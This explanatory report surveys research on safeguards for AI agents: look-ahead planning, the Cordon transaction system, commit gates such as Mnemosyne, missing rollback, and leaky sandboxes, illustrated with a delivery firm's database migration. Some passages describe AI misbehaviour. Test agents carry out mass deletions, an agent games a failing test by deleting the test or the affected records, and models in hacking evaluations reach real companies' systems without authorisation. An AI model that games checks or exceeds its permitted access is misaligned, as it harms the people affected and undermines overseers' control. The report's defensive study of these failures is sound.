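Mei and colleagues' agent first looks up tutorials. It then proposes several actions, predicts the next few steps after each, ranks the predicted sequences, and carries out the first action of the best one. Its performance improved as it looked further ahead, up to about three steps. On 87 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop software, it solved 38.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 31.2% for the best alternative. This is a gain of about seven percentage points, which they report as a relative improvement of 23.4%. On 113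 WebArena tasks, the gain with the same model was only about two points. All these tasks had existing tutorials. When Mei and colleagues instead generated tutorials from recordings of other tasks, the agent gained two to three points on OSWorld.

The agent in Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *WebATLAS*, uses memory in place of imagination. Before the real work starts, simple explorer agents wander through the site and record what each action led to. During a task, the agent looks up the recorded result of each action it is considering, follows the records for several steps, and discounts each path by how uncertain its steps are:

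$$\text{score of a path} = \text{value} \times \prod_{\text{steps}} (1 - \text{uncertainty}).$$

A path with a value of 0.9 and uncertainties of 10% and 50% scores 0.41. A path with a value of 0.6 and two uncertainties of 10% each scores 0.49, so the agent prefers it.

WebATLAS solved 63.0% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, compared with 47.9% for the agent it was built on. Giving that agent a memory of raw pages lowered its result to 44.8%, while a memory of short summaries of what changed raised it to 57.4%. The rest of the gain came from adding a planner and the look-ahead together, so we can't tell how much the look-ahead contributed.

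If no explorer has tried an action, the memory returns only a placeholder. Yet the firm most needs to know the results of actions that nobody should try casually. An explorer can find out what "Place order" does only by placing an order, which is harmless in a benchmark's simulated shop but costs money in a real one. The firm can build a test copy of its own booking site, but for a supplier's site it has to rely on tutorials. Newer language models may predict better than those in these studies, but they don't have access to the contents of a supplier's server.

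### Holding changes back until the end

The agent can make its changes on a private copy and hold anything addressed to the outside world, instead of predicting the outcome. This extends the deferred checks of databases to a whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this.

Their main example is an agent that investigates a computer failure. It reads a log that happens to contain a secret access key, summarises the log, and drafts a message about it to the staff. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. A filter that looks only at the message can't reliably tell where its contents came from. Cordon therefore treats everything the agent does for one task as a single unit, a *semantic transaction*, and decides about all of it together:

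1. *Prepare.* Cordon intercepts each call that the agent makes to a tool. It applies file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read but nobody else can. It puts messages and other external actions in an *outbox* without sending them. It also records which earlier results each new result, change or message came from.
2. *Validate.* Cordon checks the changes, the outbox and the record of origins together. Here it would find the path from the key to the staff message.
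3. *Commit or abort.* If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the approved changes to the real files and releases the messages. Otherwise it throws away the shadow copy and cancels whatever is in the outbox.

The condition for a transaction *T* is

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D).$$

$C_t$ stands for what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do, and what the firm's policy allows. $E$ is the set of external effects, which must all still be in the outbox. $W$ and $D$ are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse. The subscript *t* is the moment of the commit. If the dispatcher cancels a job at 11:55, a transaction that was valid at 11:00 is no longer valid at noon.

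Cordon also lists what it is about to commit, in case the computer crashes. If the crash comes just before the commit is complete, Cordon compares the staged files with the list after the restart, then finishes the commit if they match or rolls it back if they don't. If the crash interrupted a command halfway through, a person has to look at it. Cordon doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

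Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as a mass deletion or a hidden change to a sensitive file. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as rules for individual tools and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14, noticed 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of violation Cordon checks for, so the result is evidence that the mechanism works, not that it would catch harms they hadn't thought of.

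The next table shows what this cost. The times are averages per workflow and include waiting for a person's approval.

| Treatment of risky actions | Time | Calls to the language model, in total | Requests for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transaction | 25.6 s | 162 | 0 |
| Person approves all | 31.4 s | 119 | 45 |
| Person rejects all | 23.6 s | 125 | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.1 s | 127 | 40 |

Without the waiting, the agent was 25% to 28% faster with Cordon than with no transaction, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Cordon cutting long unsafe runs short. Ordinary tasks have no unsafe runs, so the firm shouldn't expect this saving on them. Cordon's own work took up 22% to 23% of the running time. If it took up the same share on an ordinary task, the task would take about 30% longer than without Cordon. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon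 as without it.

In all 15 trials, Cordon undid a failed step without leaving traces, and the agent could continue. Rolling back took about 4 milliseconds. The restore command in Git, a program for keeping old versions of files, typically left 73 differences because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials and failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions.

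### A database migration and 300 e-mails

Suppose the firm's database stores each customer's delivery window as text, such as "9 to 11". The firm asks an agent to replace the text with separate start and end times, round them to full hours, and e-mail the 300 customers whose windows change. Three constraints apply. Every customer must have a start time that is earlier than their end time, no orders may go missing, and the alarm codes in the notes field must never leave the firm.

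| Step | Where it happens | What is broken in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Add two empty time fields | Copy of the database | No customer has a start or end time |
| Fill them in from the text | Copy of the database | Some customers still have no times |
| Delete the text field | Copy of the database | The old booking page couldn't use the copy |
| Draft the e-mails | Outbox | They announce times that aren't in the live database yet |
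| Replace the live database | Live system | Nothing, if the check was right |
| Release the e-mails | Customers' inboxes | Nothing, if the check was right |

The rules about times and orders only have to hold at the end, because nobody delivers parcels from the copy, but the rule about alarm codes has to hold throughout. A code in an outbox draft is still only a candidate violation, which the check can catch. But Cordon intercepts the agent's tool calls, not the text it passes to its language model. If another company hosts the model, the agent discloses the codes to that company as soon as it reads the notes. The firm should therefore remove the notes field from the agent's copy before the work begins and restore it when the copy replaces the live database.

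Before the commit, the firm needs to establish the following:

- Every customer in the copy has valid times, and all the orders are there.
- The live database hasn't changed since the agent copied it. If a new customer signed up at 10:30, replacing the database would delete her record.
- Each e-mail goes to the right customer, gives the time in the new record, and contains nothing from the notes.
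- The dispatcher still wants the change, and the agent has permission to write to these customers.
- Someone can restore the old database if necessary.

(Cordon's prototype stages changes to files. For a database on its own server, the firm would have to set up the copy and the swap itself.)

The database should change before the e-mails go out, because the firm can restore only the database. Suppose the mail server breaks down after sending 180 messages. The other 120 stay in the outbox, and each message carries a unique label so that a second attempt doesn't send anyone the same e-mail twice. If the firm then discovers that the agent rounded the times wrongly, it can restore the database and cancel the 120 unsent messages. For the 180 already sent, it can only send a correction. This is *compensation*, a new action that tries to make up for an old one. A correction doesn't help a customer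 who has already swapped shifts at work to be at home at the wrong time.

An outbox also doesn't work if the agent needs a reply. If it has to ask some customers which of two windows they prefer, they can't answer while the question is still in the outbox, so the firm has to commit the questions before the migration. If the migration fails, the customers have been asked about windows that won't happen. Database researchers call a chain of separately committed steps, each with its own compensation, a *saga*.

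### Checking results and repairs

A migration can satisfy all three of the firm's constraints and still be wrong, for example if the agent reads "9 to 11" as nine to eleven at night. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) makes the quality of the result one of the conditions for committing. It adapts the four classic database guarantees to agents: a task's effects become visible together or not at all, the result has to fit the task and the evidence, agents working in parallel must not spoil each other's work, and committed results survive a crash.

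One data analysis agent works in cycles of exploring, acting and validating. If validation fails, the agent tries again, and the system keeps the failed attempt out of its memory so that later steps can't build on it. Part of the validation uses the language model's confidence, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the pieces of its answer. For example, if an answer has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is 0.6. The system calculates this with and without the evidence that the agent collected. If the model's confidence that "9 to 11" means the morning is 0.6 both with and without data on past delivery times, the data probably didn't support the answer, so the system checks it more closely.

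This is a sensible warning sign, but it can miss a wrong answer that misleading evidence supports, and it can flag a right answer that the model was already sure of. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement over other leading agents on standard benchmarks. That figure measures how well the agent does its tasks and doesn't measure how well the system undoes failed ones.

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) treats everything a language model produces as a proposal and has an ordinary program with fixed rules decide whether to commit it. The program checks the proposal against a written list of constraints and the current state of the work, then either adds it to a permanent log or rejects it and records why. The decision depends on the proposal's content, not on which model produced it. The system takes external actions only after the log has recorded them.

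The same gate applies to repairs, and Mnemosyne adds rules not spelled out in Cordon's account. A repair may not destroy the evidence that prompted it. Suppose a nightly test reports that 12 customers have no delivery window. An agent could clear the report by deleting the test, or the 12 customers. The gate rejects both unless the original problem is solved. A compensation also may not invalidate later work. If 40 bookings have come in since the migration, restoring yesterday's database would delete them, so the agent has to propose a repair that keeps them. The gate also protects promises. In Chang and Geng's example, an agent rearranges a family's Thanksgiving after a delayed flight and silently drops the plan to pick up Grandma, so the gate rejects the new schedule.

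In nine safety tests, Mnemosyne rejected every violation the tests targeted, and the gate reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6%. In small trials with four language models, it rejected 16 of the 40 changes that the models proposed partway through a task. Chang and Geng acknowledge that the guarantees depend on how good the list of constraints is. If nobody has written down that the firm doesn't deliver at night, the gate will admit the wrong reading of "9 to 11".

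This kind of gate checks only the actions an agent proposes, not its reasoning. That seems right, because considering a forbidden option is different from acting on it, and training a model against such reasoning may hide the reasoning rather than remove it.

### Missing rollback and leaky sandboxes

Few researchers have built ways to undo what an agent did. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions and other records from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving this information and only 27 with any rollback mechanism. The 27 cover three kinds of rollback: correcting the agent's own records, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing effects in the outside world. Ding and colleagues consider the last kind rarer still. They don't claim their survey is complete, but a few missed papers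 wouldn't close the gap between 269 and 27.

Rollback is hard to add once an agent is in use. Suppose an agent has used a false record about road closures for a month. To repair the damage, the firm has to know which e-mails and bookings relied on that record, which is possible only if the agent noted which records it used each time it acted.

Staging and testing also work only if the agent's actions reach the copy and not the real system. On 30 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three cases in which a model reached the internet during a test of its hacking skills and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, with a different organisation affected each time (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that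 the tests should have run in isolated, fictional environments. The company blamed a "configuration error", according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

These violations were meant to be simulated, but the configuration error turned them into real ones. A test of hacking skills instructs the model to break into something, so the main safeguard has to be the sandbox rather than the model's own caution. Testers also can't count on the model to notice that it has reached real systems and stop. Paganini reports that the three models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

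The firm could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if its test copy of the database included the password for the live e-mail account. A rehearsal of the migration would then send 300 real e-mails. Before the agent starts, someone should remove all live passwords from the copy, block outgoing connections, and check whether e-mail can still get out by trying to send a message from inside the sandbox to one of the firm's own addresses.
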